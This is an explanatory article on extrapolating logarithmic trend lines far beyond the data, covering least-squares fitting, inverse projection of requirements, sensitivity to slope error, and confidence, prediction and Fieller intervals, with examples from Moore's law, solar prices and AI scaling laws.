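# Extrapolating logarithmic trend lines far beyond the data

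## What a logarithmic trend line is and how a requirement is read from it

A logarithmic trend line is a fitted line that is straight on a chart with at least one logarithmic axis. Equal distances along such an axis represent multiplication by the same factor. Engineers, economists and AI researchers use these lines to describe quantities that range from very small to very large, and then extend them past the data. Sometimes they want to predict the result at a future date or a higher level of spending. Often they start from a goal and ask how much computing power, money, production or time it will take, and the answer can be a million times more than anyone has tried.

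The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to produce it. The logarithm of 100 is 2, because 10² = 100, and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Logarithms need not be whole numbers. For example, 50 lies between 10 and 100, and its logarithm is about 1.7. An increase of 1 in the logarithm multiplies the number by ten, which is one order of magnitude. Six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million.

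The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so steady percentage growth becomes a straight line when the logarithm is plotted over time. Duke University's *The logarithm transformation* illustrates this with a series of car sales whose natural logarithm (base 2.718 instead of 10) climbs from about 1.5 to 4.0 over 25 years. That is 0.1 a year, which in natural logarithms means growth of roughly 10% a year. Changing the base only multiplies every logarithm by a constant, so any base will work, but base 10 is convenient because each unit is one order of magnitude.

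On a logarithmic axis, the marks 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from one million to ten million. It is easy to extend such an axis by a few centimetres, but those centimetres may represent a thousandfold increase in cost.

### The three common forms

What a straight line means depends on which axis is logarithmic. If only the input is, the line has the form

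y = a + b·log10(x)

where x is the input, y the result, a the intercept (the value of y where log10(x) is zero, that is, at x = 1) and b the slope. Every tenfold increase in the input adds the same b points to the result. AI companies have published charts of this kind, with a test score on the vertical axis and computing power on the horizontal one. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) cautions that they flatter progress, since each equal step upwards costs an equal multiple of what came before. One of its examples is a chart of results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people. The high-compute version of OpenAI's o3 model sits only moderately to the right of the low-compute version of the earlier o1, yet it used more than 1,000 times as much computing. The slope also differs a good deal from one test to another: *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM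 Evaluation* (2026) reports gains from larger budgets of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) that vary sharply across benchmarks and eventually level off.

Exponential change over time puts the logarithm on the result instead:

log10(y) = a + k·t

Here t is the date, and y changes by a factor of 10^k each year. A quantity that doubles every year has k = 0.30, because the logarithm of 2 is 0.30. The best-known example of such a trend is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. According to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), the traditional way to apply Moore's law to costs is to regress the logarithm of cost on time, which gives the same kind of line with a negative slope.

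With both axes logarithmic, a straight line is a power law:

log10(y) = a + k·log10(x)

or, without the logarithms, y = A·x^k, where A = 10^a. A tenfold increase in x multiplies y by 10^k. Wright's law, named after the aerospace engineer Theodore Paul Wright, is a power law that relates the cost of a technology to the total amount ever produced. For solar panels, Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%* puts the fall in price at 20% for every doubling of installed capacity, which corresponds to a slope of about −0.32. A tenfold cut in price would then take a little over ten doublings, or nearly 1,300 times the capacity.

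AI researchers also use power laws, which they call scaling laws. These are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. The straight line usually describes only part of the error. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) first subtract a floor, the error that would remain however large the model grew, and the error above this floor follows a straight line on log-log axes. The visual slope of such a chart is a poor guide to how quickly error falls, because the two axes can have different scales. In the well-known scaling charts that Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses, the resources range over orders of magnitude while the error spans about half an order of magnitude, and the axes are stretched so that the line runs from corner to corner.

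*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) allows that Moore's and Wright's laws can both hold for the same technology. Suppose cost y follows a power law in cumulative production x, and cumulative production grows exponentially, so that log10(x) = c + g·t. Substituting this into the power law gives log10(y) = (a + k·c) + k·g·t, a straight line in time. The two laws then fit the past equally well, but their forecasts differ if growth in production speeds up or slows down.

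### Why people extend such lines

The most obvious reason to extrapolate is that no one has come near the goal, so there is nothing to measure. When Gordon Moore wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), the cheapest way to make a component was to put about 50 of them on a chip. He had five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The number of components had roughly doubled each year, and he extended that line to reach 65,000 for 1975, three orders of magnitude above the chips of his day.

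Moore's extrapolation worked. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he reported that complexity had approximately doubled every year since the first integrated circuits. Since 1959, larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20, finer lines about 32, and cleverer circuits and devices about 100. He lowered the slope to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade because he thought cleverer circuits and devices could contribute only another factor of four.

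Cost is another reason to extrapolate from small trials. They are cheap, while a full-scale trial may use up the budget that the forecast is supposed to justify. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) faced this problem with AI models for particle physics. They used small training runs to fit a formula with one power-law term for model size and another for data, then trained five larger models to check it. The largest used 113 times the computing power of the biggest run in the fit, and all five errors were within one percent of the prediction. That is a success, but the measured error fell by only about 3.5% from the smallest of the five models to the largest, so one percent is a less demanding standard than it sounds. The extrapolation also covered about two orders of magnitude in computing power, and many projections go much further.

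Extending a trend line that has stayed roughly straight for decades seems more modest than predicting a bend. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites work, going back to Moore, in which the performance of individual technologies improves exponentially over the long term. Our World in Data charts the price declines of 66 technologies, and its series of solar module prices runs from 1975 to 2024. But *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity* warns that any formula for a technology's cost is likely to fail once the technology changes substantially.

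### Fitting the line

Suppose a system has been tested at five levels of input, each ten times the last, and each test produced a score. The input could be in any unit, such as dollars or hours of computing.

| Input x | log10(x) | Score y | Score on the fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10.2 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 16 | 15.3 | +0.7 |
| 100 | 2 | 19 | 20.4 | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 27 | 25.5 | +1.5 |
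| 10,000 | 4 | 30 | 30.6 | −0.6 |

The scores rise by about five points per order of magnitude, but no straight line passes through all five data points. The usual way to choose a line is least squares, which picks the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the vertical gap between a data point and the line. Squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling and makes one large gap count for more than several small ones.

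There is no need to search for this line by trial and error. Start with the average of the logarithms, which is 2, and the average score, which is 20.4. The least-squares line always passes through this average point, the pivot. To get the slope, multiply each point's horizontal distance from the pivot by its vertical distance and add up the products, which gives 51. Then divide by the sum of the squared horizontal distances, which is 10. The slope is 5.1. Going back two steps from the pivot to log10(x) = 0 gives the intercept, 20.4 − 2 × 5.1 = 10.2, and so the line is

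y = 10.2 + 5.1·log10(x)

The points farthest from the average input have the most influence on the slope. The two at the ends contribute 40 of the 51 in that sum, and the middle one, which is at the average input, contributes nothing.

R² measures how closely the points follow the line, as the share of the variation in the results that the line accounts for. The squared distances of the five scores from their average add up to 265.2, and the squared residuals from the fitted line add up to 5.1, so R² is 1 − 5.1/265.2, or 0.98. Real data are often much messier. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) related the error rates of published image-recognition models to the computing power they used, and found that computing power accounted for 43% of the variance. R² describes the fit only over the range of the data, and a curve that fits these five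 points about as well could give very different values further out.

### Reading the line in two directions

To project forward, we choose an input and read the expected result off the line. At an input of 100,000, ten times that of the last trial, the logarithm is 5 and the line gives 10.2 + 5.1 × 5 = 35.7. At an input of one million, it gives 40.8.

An inverse projection starts from the result. Suppose the goal is a score of 60, twice the best so far. Set the line equal to the target and solve for the input:

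60 = 10.2 + 5.1·log10(x)

log10(x) = (60 − 10.2) / 5.1 = 9.76

x = 10^9.76 ≈ 5.8 billion

The largest input anyone has tried is 10,000. Each extra point on the score multiplies the required input by about 1.57, so ten extra points multiply it by about 91. Doubling the score takes about 580,000 times as much input, an increase of nearly six orders of magnitude, but the trials behind this estimate span only four.

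Statisticians have long used the same procedure to calibrate instruments. In an example from NIST's *Single-Use Calibration Intervals*, a line relates pressure to temperature, and a pressure reading of 178 corresponds to a temperature of (178 − 7.749)/3.930, or about 43. On a logarithmic axis, the same division gives only the exponent, and ten must then be raised to that power. Because the exponent comes from dividing by an estimated slope, a small error in the slope can become a very large error in the 5.8 billion.

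Because the inputs here are exact and the scores are noisy, the appropriate method is to fit the score to the logarithm of the input and then invert the line. Swapping the axes and fitting the logarithm of the input to the score would avoid the division, and Parker, Vining and colleagues say in *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression* that many practitioners at NASA do this when they calibrate instruments. But least squares assumes that the variable used to make the prediction has negligible measurement error, and after the swap that variable is the noisy score. The swap also gives a different line, because least squares then minimises horizontal gaps instead of vertical ones. With the invented data, the requirement for a score of 60 drops to about 4.1 billion, even though R² is 0.98 either way.

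The other two forms invert in the same way. For exponential change, solving for t gives the date at which a trend reaches a target. For a power law in which error falls as x^(−α), Zhao and Ren show that halving the excess error multiplies the required resource by 2^(1/α). This factor is 4 when α is 0.5 and 1,024 when α is 0.1.

Thompson and colleagues made inverse projections of this kind for five AI tasks. In one of their fits for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, computing power rose as roughly the 14th power of the factor by which the error rate fell. The best error rate at the time was 11.5%. Getting to 5% means dividing the error by 2.3, and 2.3 to the 14th power is about 100,000, so the projected requirement rose from about 10¹⁴ to about 10¹⁹ gigaflops (billions of arithmetic operations). For an error rate of 1%, the projected requirement was 10²⁸ gigaflops, at an estimated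 cost of 10²⁰ dollars. They did not expect anyone to spend this, but offered the figures as a measure of how much more efficient the methods would have to become.

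## How a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the answer

The ImageNet projection depends heavily on the exponent of 14 that relates computing power to improvement in the error rate. Cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 1% means dividing it by 11.5, so each unit of the exponent multiplies the computing power required by 11.5. If the exponent were 13, the requirement would be 11.5 times smaller. A 7% change in one fitted number therefore changes the answer by more than a factor of ten. This can happen whenever someone solves a fitted line for an input on a logarithmic axis.

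### Turning the line about its pivot

If the pivot lies at log10(x) = ū and a score of ȳ, we can write the least-squares line without an intercept:

y = ȳ + b·(log10(x) − ū)

Setting y equal to the target y* and solving for the input gives

log10(x*) = ū + (y* − ȳ)/b

Shalabh and Toutenburg (2005), in *Consequences of Departure from Normality on the Properties of Calibration Estimators*, write the classical estimate for calibrating an instrument in the same form. We start at the pivot and move along the input axis by (y* − ȳ)/b. This distance, L, is the log distance from the pivot to the target, in orders of magnitude.

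In the running example, the pivot is at log10(x) = 2, where the score is 20.4, and the target score is 60. The score has to rise by 39.6 points at 5.1 points per order of magnitude, so L is 39.6/5.1, or 7.76. The relevant distance here is L, which is measured from the middle of the data, rather than the 5.76 orders of magnitude between the largest trial and the target.

Now multiply the slope by (1 + ε), so that ε is −0.1 for a slope 10% lower. The distance becomes L/(1 + ε), which differs from L by −Lε/(1 + ε). The required input is therefore multiplied by

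10^(−Lε/(1 + ε))

If the slope is 10% lower, at 4.59, the distance grows to 8.63 and the requirement rises from 5.8 billion to 42 billion, a factor of about 7.3. If the slope is 10% higher, at 5.61, the distance shrinks to 7.06 and the requirement falls to 1.1 billion, a factor of about 5.1. These lines would be hard to tell apart on a chart of the five data points. Even at the ends of the data, they are only one point above or below the fitted line, and two of the residuals are larger than that. With so few data points, a 10% error in the slope would not be unusual.

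A single measurement can cause much of such an error. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace how a mistake in one data point passes through a least-squares line to a distant forecast. The forecast is a weighted sum of the measured results. If there are K measurements, the weight on measurement j is

1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

where u_j is the logarithm of that measurement's input, u* is the logarithm of the input where we read the forecast, and S is the sum of the squared horizontal distances from the pivot. In the running example K is 5 and S is 10. At the projected requirement, the last score has a weight of 0.2 + 7.76 × 2/10 = 1.75, while the middle score has a weight of 0.2. If the last test had produced 29 instead of 30, the slope would be 4.9, the average score 20.2 and the requirement 13 billion, which is 2.3 times the original figure. Taking one point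 off the middle score would raise the requirement by only 9%. Someone with time to repeat a few tests should therefore start with those at the ends of the range.

### Why holding the intercept fixed gives a different figure

A quick way to test another slope is to put it into the fitted equation without changing the intercept. With a slope of 4.59 and the old intercept of 10.2, the exponent is 49.8/4.59, or 10.85, and the requirement is 71 billion. That is about 12 times the original figure, compared with 7.3 times when the line was turned about its pivot.

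Keeping the intercept fixed rotates the line about x = 1. The target is 9.76 orders of magnitude from that point, instead of 7.76 from the pivot, so the same 10% change in slope changes the answer more. The new line also runs below most of the data, and at the average input it is a full point below the average score. The sum of squared residuals rises from 5.1 to 12.9, compared with 7.7 when the line is rotated about its pivot to the same slope. The factor of 12 therefore combines the effects of two errors, a shallower slope and a line that sits too low.

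The size of the increase also depends on the unit used for the inputs. If inputs recorded in dollars are converted to tenths of a cent, every logarithm goes up by 3, the slope stays at 5.1 and the intercept drops to −5.1. Lowering the slope by 10% with that intercept fixed raises the requirement by a factor of about 26. The trials and the target are the same as before, but x = 1 now means a tenth of a cent instead of a dollar, so the line is held fixed at a different point. If the line is instead held fixed at the pivot, the same 10% change raises the requirement by a factor of 7.3 in either unit.

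Another fixed point is the right choice if a theory or a very precise measurement settles the value at some input. The line then has to pass through that point, and L should be measured from there to the target.

### How much different errors matter

The table shows the formula's results for four distances and four sizes of error. A slope lower by the percentage shown multiplies the requirement by the figure after ×, and a slope higher by that percentage divides it by the figure after ÷.

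| Distance L from pivot to target | 2% error | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | ×1.05, ÷1.05 | ×1.13, ÷1.12 | ×1.29, ÷1.23 | ×1.8, ÷1.5 |
| 3 orders of magnitude | ×1.15, ÷1.15 | ×1.4, ÷1.4 | ×2.2, ÷1.9 | ×5.6, ÷3.2 |
| 6 orders of magnitude | ×1.3, ÷1.3 | ×2.1, ÷1.9 | ×4.6, ÷3.5 | ×32, ÷10 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | ×1.6, ÷1.6 | ×3.4, ÷3.0 | ×13, ÷8.1 | ×320, ÷46 |

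A 20% error in the slope still gives an answer that is good enough for many purposes when extrapolating over one order of magnitude, but over ten orders of magnitude the answer can be anywhere from 46 times too small to 320 times too large.

The formula also gives the accuracy the slope needs. The requirement grows tenfold when the slope drops by a fraction 1/(L + 1), which is about 11% for the running example and 9% for a target ten orders of magnitude away. In the running example, the requirement more than doubles if the slope drops by more than 3.7%, and an R² of 0.98 does not guarantee that the slope is that accurate.

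Errors of 20% in the slope are plausible. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent of a fitted scaling law ranges from 0.048 to 0.074, a difference of 54%, depending on the limit set for the error floor.

### Rounding the slope

Some slope errors come from copying an equation, not from noise in the data. OfficeToolTips' *Logarithmic trend equation and forecast* gives Excel's logarithmic trendline as y = a·ln(x) + b, where a is the slope and ln is the natural logarithm. This means y changes by a each time x is multiplied by 2.718. To convert the running example's slope to this form, we divide 5.1 by 2.3026, the natural logarithm of 10, and get 2.2149.

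According to Microsoft's *Display more digits in trendline equation coefficients in Excel*, the chart label shows the first five digits of each coefficient. Five digits are enough here, since a slope of 2.2149 reproduces the 5.8 billion almost exactly. But if someone rounds the slope to 2 and keeps the intercept of 10.2, the natural logarithm of the requirement becomes 49.8/2, or 24.9. The requirement is then e^24.9, about 65 billion, which is 11 times too high. This rounding lowers the slope by 9.7% and leaves the intercept unchanged, so the error is close to the factor of 12 above. With a slope of 2.2 the answer would be 16% too high, and with 2.21 it would be 5% too high.

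Microsoft's *Chart trendline formula is inaccurate in Excel* warns that the displayed equation may give inaccurate results when people enter x values by hand, and recommends displaying more decimal places. Taking the coefficients from the LINEST function is safer still, because it returns them unrounded. Even then, it is easy to forget which logarithm the spreadsheet used. Dividing 49.8 by 2.2149 gives 22.48, which is an exponent of e. Treating it as an exponent of ten overstates the requirement by a factor of about five trillion.

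A well-known 2022 paper on training language models, by Hoffmann and colleagues, contains a case of harmful rounding. When Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate one of its fits in *Chinchilla Scaling*, they found that the printed equation matched the data badly, partly because the exponent for the amount of training data was 0.2849 in the paper's source files but 0.28 in the published text. They calculate that, for a typical data set of 10^11 tokens, this 1.7% difference overstates the part of the model's error that depends on data by about 13%.

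The coefficient in front of that term did not change to compensate, so the line pivoted around the point for a data set of one token, eleven orders of magnitude from the point of interest. The discrepancy is larger when solving for the amount of data. The rounded formula requires 56% more data to reduce this part of the error to the level that the unrounded formula gives at 10^11 tokens.

### Which readings go wrong by a factor

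The size of the error depends on whether we use the line to predict the score at a given input or to find the input needed for a given score. At an input of 5.8 billion, the fitted line in the running example gives a score of 60, and the line with a slope 10% lower gives 56. The predicted score is therefore off by four points, a tenth of the 39.6-point rise from the pivot. To reach 60 on the shallower line, which rises 4.59 points per order of magnitude, the input has to increase by another 0.86 of an order of magnitude, which is the same factor of 7.3 as before.

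When a quantity changes exponentially over time, a small error in the slope can make its projected value wrong by a factor of two. A quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years. If the slope on the logarithmic chart were 10% lower, the quantity would double only nine times in those ten years and grow 512-fold. The projected date changes less, since the lower slope delays the 1,024-fold mark from year 10 to a little after year 11.

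This delay is proportional to the time from the pivot to the target. Suppose the data cover the last six years evenly, so that the pivot is three years ago, and the trend reaches its target seven years from now, which is ten years after the pivot. A slope 10% lower then delays the target by 1.1 years, or 16% of the remaining wait.

With a power law, an error in the slope multiplies the answer by a factor, which can be above or below 1. The table below gives the six cases for a slope that is 10% shallower (closer to zero). G is the factor by which the result grows or shrinks along the fitted line between the pivot and the point of interest.

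| Form of the line | What we read | Effect of a slope 10% shallower |
|---|---|---|
| Score against log input | Score at a chosen input | The change since the pivot is 10% smaller |
| Score against log input | Input for a chosen score | The input is 10^(L/9) times larger |
| Log quantity against date | Quantity at a chosen date | G becomes G^0.9 |
| Log quantity against date | Date for a chosen quantity | The time since the pivot is 11% longer |
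| Power law | Result at a chosen input | G becomes G^0.9 |
| Power law | Input for a chosen result | The input is 10^(L/9) times larger |

Predicted dates also change little if every measurement is off by the same factor. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, extrapolates the time horizon of AI systems. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability. METR notes that if all of its measurements were off by a factor of ten, the arrival dates would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take about 23 months at roughly seven months each.

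An error that affects every measurement equally moves the whole line up or down without tilting it, so the delay is the same for near and distant targets. If the error were larger for recent systems than for old ones, the line would tilt and the delay would be longer for more distant targets. In a later note on the limitations of this work, METR (2026) considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than the exact time horizon of any one model. In its view, whether GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds makes little difference to the result.

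Estimates of required computing power can vary widely between curves that fit the data about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed an artificial data set and found two scaling laws that fitted it almost equally well, both within 1% of the best achievable fit by the usual measure. Extrapolated to 300 times the range of the data, they differed by a factor of 74.6 in the computing power needed to reach the same error. On four real data sets, fits at least as good as the one from a standard fitting procedure differed by factors of between 14 and 146. Slope errors alone do not explain these gaps, because the fitted curves also differed in their error floors, and on the real data the standard procedure had stopped short of the best fit. Still, all of these curves would have looked acceptable on a chart of the data.

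### Why the errors are lopsided

In the running example, a slope 10% too low changes the answer far more than one 10% too high. The distance L has the slope in its denominator, so lowering the slope by 10% lengthens L by a ninth, while raising it by 10% shortens L by only an eleventh. Raising ten to the resulting power makes the difference much larger. The lower slope adds about 37 billion to the requirement, and the higher slope subtracts less than 5 billion.

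This makes the mean a poor summary. If three slopes are equally likely, the fitted one, one 10% lower and one 10% higher, the required inputs are 5.8 billion, 42 billion and 1.1 billion, with a mean of 16 billion. If we add two more slopes, 30% lower and 30% higher, the lowest slope requires an input of about 12 trillion, and the mean of the five rises to 2.5 trillion. The median is 5.8 billion in both cases.

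Parker and colleagues recount an old objection to inverse projection: if the estimated slope is normally distributed, its reciprocal has infinite variance, because the slope could be arbitrarily close to zero. They consider this harmless for good instruments. A slope of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, is a hundred standard deviations from zero. In their simulations, though, noisier instruments gave much less precise answers. With six readings, raising the noise fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, made the average 95% interval for the input about ten times as wide at the ends of the tested range.

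The problem is more serious on a logarithmic axis because the reciprocal of the slope becomes an exponent. If the slope follows a bell curve, the mean requirement is infinite, even if we discard every slope below zero. As the slope approaches zero, the requirement rises too quickly for the low probability of such slopes to offset it.

Averaging the exponents before raising ten to a power gives the geometric mean, which is much less sensitive to extreme values. METR uses it to combine different people's times on the same task, and reports that the ordinary mean would have been about 25% higher. For the five slopes above, the geometric mean of the requirements is 13 billion, which is far below 2.5 trillion but still more than twice the median, because dividing by the slope has already skewed the exponents.

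Even with small errors, the average exponent is slightly too high for targets above the pivot. Parker and colleagues derive an approximate bias that is zero at the pivot and grows in proportion to the distance from it. Shalabh and Toutenburg note that this leading term is the same whether or not the errors are normally distributed. With the scatter in the invented data, the bias is about 0.05 of an order of magnitude at the target, which raises the requirement by 12%.

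The median avoids these distortions because a shallower slope always gives a larger requirement, even after the division and the exponentiation. We can count a slope of zero or less as an infinite requirement. If the median of the plausible slopes is 5.1, the median requirement is therefore 5.8 billion.

Forecasters use the same property whenever they fit a model to logarithms and then convert the results back. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* describes the converted forecast as the median and the prediction with the smallest mean absolute error. But medians do not add up, as R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) points out. The median total cost of ten projects is generally not the sum of their median costs, so someone budgeting for all ten may need means. For a distant inverse projection, the mean will depend mostly on how much probability the forecaster gives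 to very shallow slopes.

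## Intervals for a projection made from a few points

Whether a slope is likely to be 10% wrong depends on how far the scores scatter about the line and how widely the inputs are spread. The slope's standard error, which is the typical size of its error due to chance in the data, combines the two. We can use it to calculate an interval for the slope, then one for the score at a distant input, and then one for the input needed to reach a target score. The last interval can be enormous even when the first two look reasonable.

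### The standard error of the slope

The residuals measure the scatter. In the running example their squares add up to 5.1. Dividing by the number of points minus two gives 1.7, and the square root of that is s, or 1.30 points. We subtract two because least squares has already chosen an intercept and a slope that keep the residuals small, so they understate the true errors. The standard error of the slope is

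s/√Sxx

where Sxx is the sum of the squared horizontal distances from the pivot. Here Sxx is 10, so the standard error is 1.30/3.16 = 0.41, about 8% of the slope.

A 95% confidence interval extends a certain number of standard errors to either side of the estimate. That number is 1.96 with plenty of data, but with few points s is uncertain, so the multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. It is 3.18 for a line through five points, 4.30 for four and 12.7 for three. The interval for the running example is 5.1 ± 1.3, or 3.8 to 6.4. If someone repeated the five tests many times and calculated an interval from each set, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true slope.

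Spreading the tests over a wider range reduces the standard error faster than adding tests within the same range. Running each of the five tests twice doubles Sxx and cuts the standard error to 0.29. If the five tests are spaced two orders of magnitude apart instead of one, the inputs run from 1 to 100 million, Sxx quadruples, and the standard error halves to 0.21. Reaching 0.21 within the original range would take 20 tests.

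In very small samples, adding tests also reduces the multiplier, from 3.18 with five tests to 2.31 with ten. That makes the slope's 95% interval almost as narrow with ten tests in the old range as with five in the wider one. The wider range is still better for a distant target because it also moves the pivot two orders of magnitude closer to the target, but its largest test would need 10,000 times as much input as the largest in the old range.

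Another option is to run ten tests within the old range, five at each end. Sxx is again 40, but without tests in the middle, no one could tell whether the relationship bends.

### Noisy inputs and the scale of the fit

So far the inputs have been exact. If the recorded inputs contain random errors, those errors spread the points out horizontally without spreading the scores, and the fitted line comes out too flat. On average the slope shrinks by roughly the factor

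V/(V + v)

where V is the variance of the true log inputs and v is the variance of the errors in recording them. In the running example V is 10/5, or 2. Suppose the recorded inputs are typically wrong by half an order of magnitude, a factor of about three, so that v is 0.25. The slope then comes out about 11% too low and the requirement about nine times too high. The standard error gives no warning of this, and more tests of the same kind do not cure it. A wider range does help: with V at 8, the same errors would flatten the slope by only 3%. A forecaster who knows v can also divide the fitted slope by the factor above.

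Error in the input flattens the fitted line when the noise is in the record of the input, as when outsiders estimate how much computing power a company used. If an experimenter instead sets a dial to 1,000 and the true input varies randomly around that setting, the variation adds scatter to the scores but does not flatten the line.

For exponential trends and power laws, where the result is also on a logarithmic axis, the forecaster can fit either a straight line to the logarithms or a curve to the raw numbers. In logarithms, a 10% miss counts the same at 1 as at 10,000. On the raw scale, the miss at 10,000 is 10,000 times larger and its square is 100 million times larger, so the largest values determine the fit.

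Suppose a quantity takes the values 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 20,000 in successive years, so that the last is twice what the earlier trend would give. A straight line through the logarithms gives growth of about 11.5 times a year. Fitting an exponential curve directly to the values gives about 20 times a year, because the curve passes almost exactly through the last two values and the others have little effect on it. Five years later the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 20.

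Hesse (2006), in *Incorrect Nonlinear Trend Curves in Excel*, considers the logarithmic fit a mistake and criticises Excel for using it, which seems too strong. If every measurement has the same typical percentage error, the logarithms have equal scatter and it is appropriate to weight them equally in a least-squares fit. If the errors have the same typical absolute size, the logarithms of the small values are very noisy, and Hesse's direct fit makes better use of the data.

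### Confidence and prediction intervals for the score

Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* sets out the formulas for two intervals around a point on the line. In the notation used here, the confidence interval for the average score at a chosen input is

ŷ ± t·s·√(1/n + d²/Sxx)

and the prediction interval for the score of a single new test at that input is

ŷ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + d²/Sxx)

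Here ŷ is the height of the fitted line, n is the number of points and d is the log distance from the pivot to the chosen input. The term 1/n reflects uncertainty about the height of the line at the pivot, where the slope does not matter. The term d²/Sxx reflects uncertainty about the slope and grows with the square of the distance. The extra 1 in the prediction interval represents the noise in the new test. More data can shrink the other two terms towards zero but does not reduce this noise.

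| Input | Fitted score | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the pivot) | 20.4 | ±1.9 | ±4.5 |
| 10,000 (the largest test) | 30.6 | ±3.2 | ±5.2 |
| 1 million | 40.8 | ±5.6 | ±6.9 |
| 5.8 billion | 60 | ±10.4 | ±11.2 |

Near the data, the prediction interval is much wider than the confidence interval for the trend line. At 5.8 billion, the two are almost the same width because the slope's uncertainty is much larger than the other sources of uncertainty. The slope term, d²/Sxx, is 6.03, while 1/n is 0.2.

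The forecast of 60 ± 10 is for an input 580,000 times larger than any in the data. But Penn State says the formulas apply only if the input lies within the scope of the model, the relationship is linear, and the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large throughout. The ±10 covers only the chance errors in five tests, assuming the line stays straight. It leaves out shocks that accumulate over time and any error from choosing the wrong formula.

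Zhao and Ren use simulated pilot runs to illustrate the same widening for AI scaling laws. Their 90% band around the forecast widens with log distance from the runs, and it is also conditional on an error floor that they fix in advance. Estimating the floor from the same runs would add uncertainty that is correlated with the uncertainty in the slope.

Forecasters sometimes report a confidence interval when they need a prediction interval. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) cautions against refitting a formula to resampled data and presenting the spread of the fits as the uncertainty of a new result, because that spread leaves out the scatter of new results around the fit. The paper instead uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of the interval from the formula's errors on a set of calibration points. For extrapolation, it takes those points from along the axis of the extrapolation.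 Conformal prediction doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve, but a 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration points, so someone with five tests can't compute one.

### The Fieller interval for the required input

We can find an interval for the requirement by testing each candidate input and keeping those the data don't rule out. The statistician Edgar Fieller worked out this method for ratios in general, and it applies here because the required log input is a ratio, calculated by dividing by the slope.

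Let d be the candidate's log distance from the pivot. The fitted line has a height of 20.4 + 5.1d there, with a standard error of s·√(1/n + d²/Sxx). If the true line reaches 60 at this input, the fitted height should differ from 60 only by chance. The candidate therefore survives if the difference is no more than t standard errors:

(20.4 + 5.1d − 60)² ≤ t²s²(1/n + d²/Sxx)

With t at 3.18 and s² at 1.7, t²s² is 17.2, so the condition becomes

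(5.1d − 39.6)² ≤ 17.2·(0.2 + d²/10)

Collecting the terms gives a quadratic inequality,

24.29d² − 403.9d + 1,564.7 ≤ 0

which holds for d between 6.14 and 10.49. The pivot is at 2, so the required input lies between 10^8.14 and 10^12.49, or from about 140 million to 3.1 trillion. The upper limit is 22,000 times the lower one, in an example where R² is 0.98.

Hirschberg and Lye (2011), in *Two Geometric Representations of Confidence Intervals for Ratios of Linear Combinations*, suspect that researchers neglect the method because the quadratic gives them no intuition for it, and they show how to read the limits off a chart instead. The chart shows the fitted line with its confidence band and a horizontal line at the target, and the limits are where the horizontal line crosses the edges of the band. In the running example, the upper edge reaches 60 at an input of 10^8.1 and the lower edge at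 10^12.5. At an input of 5.8 billion, the band extends only about ten points above and below the fitted line, but its edges climb so slowly that ten points correspond to roughly two orders of magnitude or more.

Solving the quadratic in general gives the limits for the log input as

ū + [L ± (t·s/b)·√(L²/Sxx + (1 − g)/n)]/(1 − g)

where L is the log distance from the pivot to the fitted requirement and g is the square of t times the slope's standard error divided by the slope. In the running example g is (1.31/5.1)², or 0.066. Dividing by 1 − g stretches the interval and shifts its middle upwards, so the upper limit is 2.7 orders of magnitude above the estimate and the lower limit only 1.6 below.

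This interval is for the input at which the average score is 60. An interval for the input behind a single test result of 60 also has to include the noise of that test, which widens it slightly, to between 10^8.0 and 10^12.6. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban explain this distinction in *investr*, an article on their software package for inverse problems, with measurements of 14 growing crystals. Using the same formula as above, they estimate that crystals reach an average weight of 8 grams after 15.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 14.7 to 17.2 hours.

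The formula can also be used to estimate how much better data would narrow the interval. If the slope and the scatter stayed the same, running each test twice would narrow it to between 10^8.8 and 10^11.0, and spreading five tests over the wider range would narrow it to between 10^9.0 and 10^10.7.

### The delta method

The delta method, which some statisticians call the Taylor method, is a common shortcut that replaces the curve relating the slope to the requirement with a straight line. Near the estimate, an error of one point in the height of the trend line moves the requirement by 1/b orders of magnitude. The standard error of the height at the target is 3.25 points, so the standard error of the log requirement is 3.25/5.1, or 0.64. Multiplying by 3.18 gives a margin of 2.03, so the interval is 9.76 ± 2.03, or from 10^7.7 to 10^11.8.

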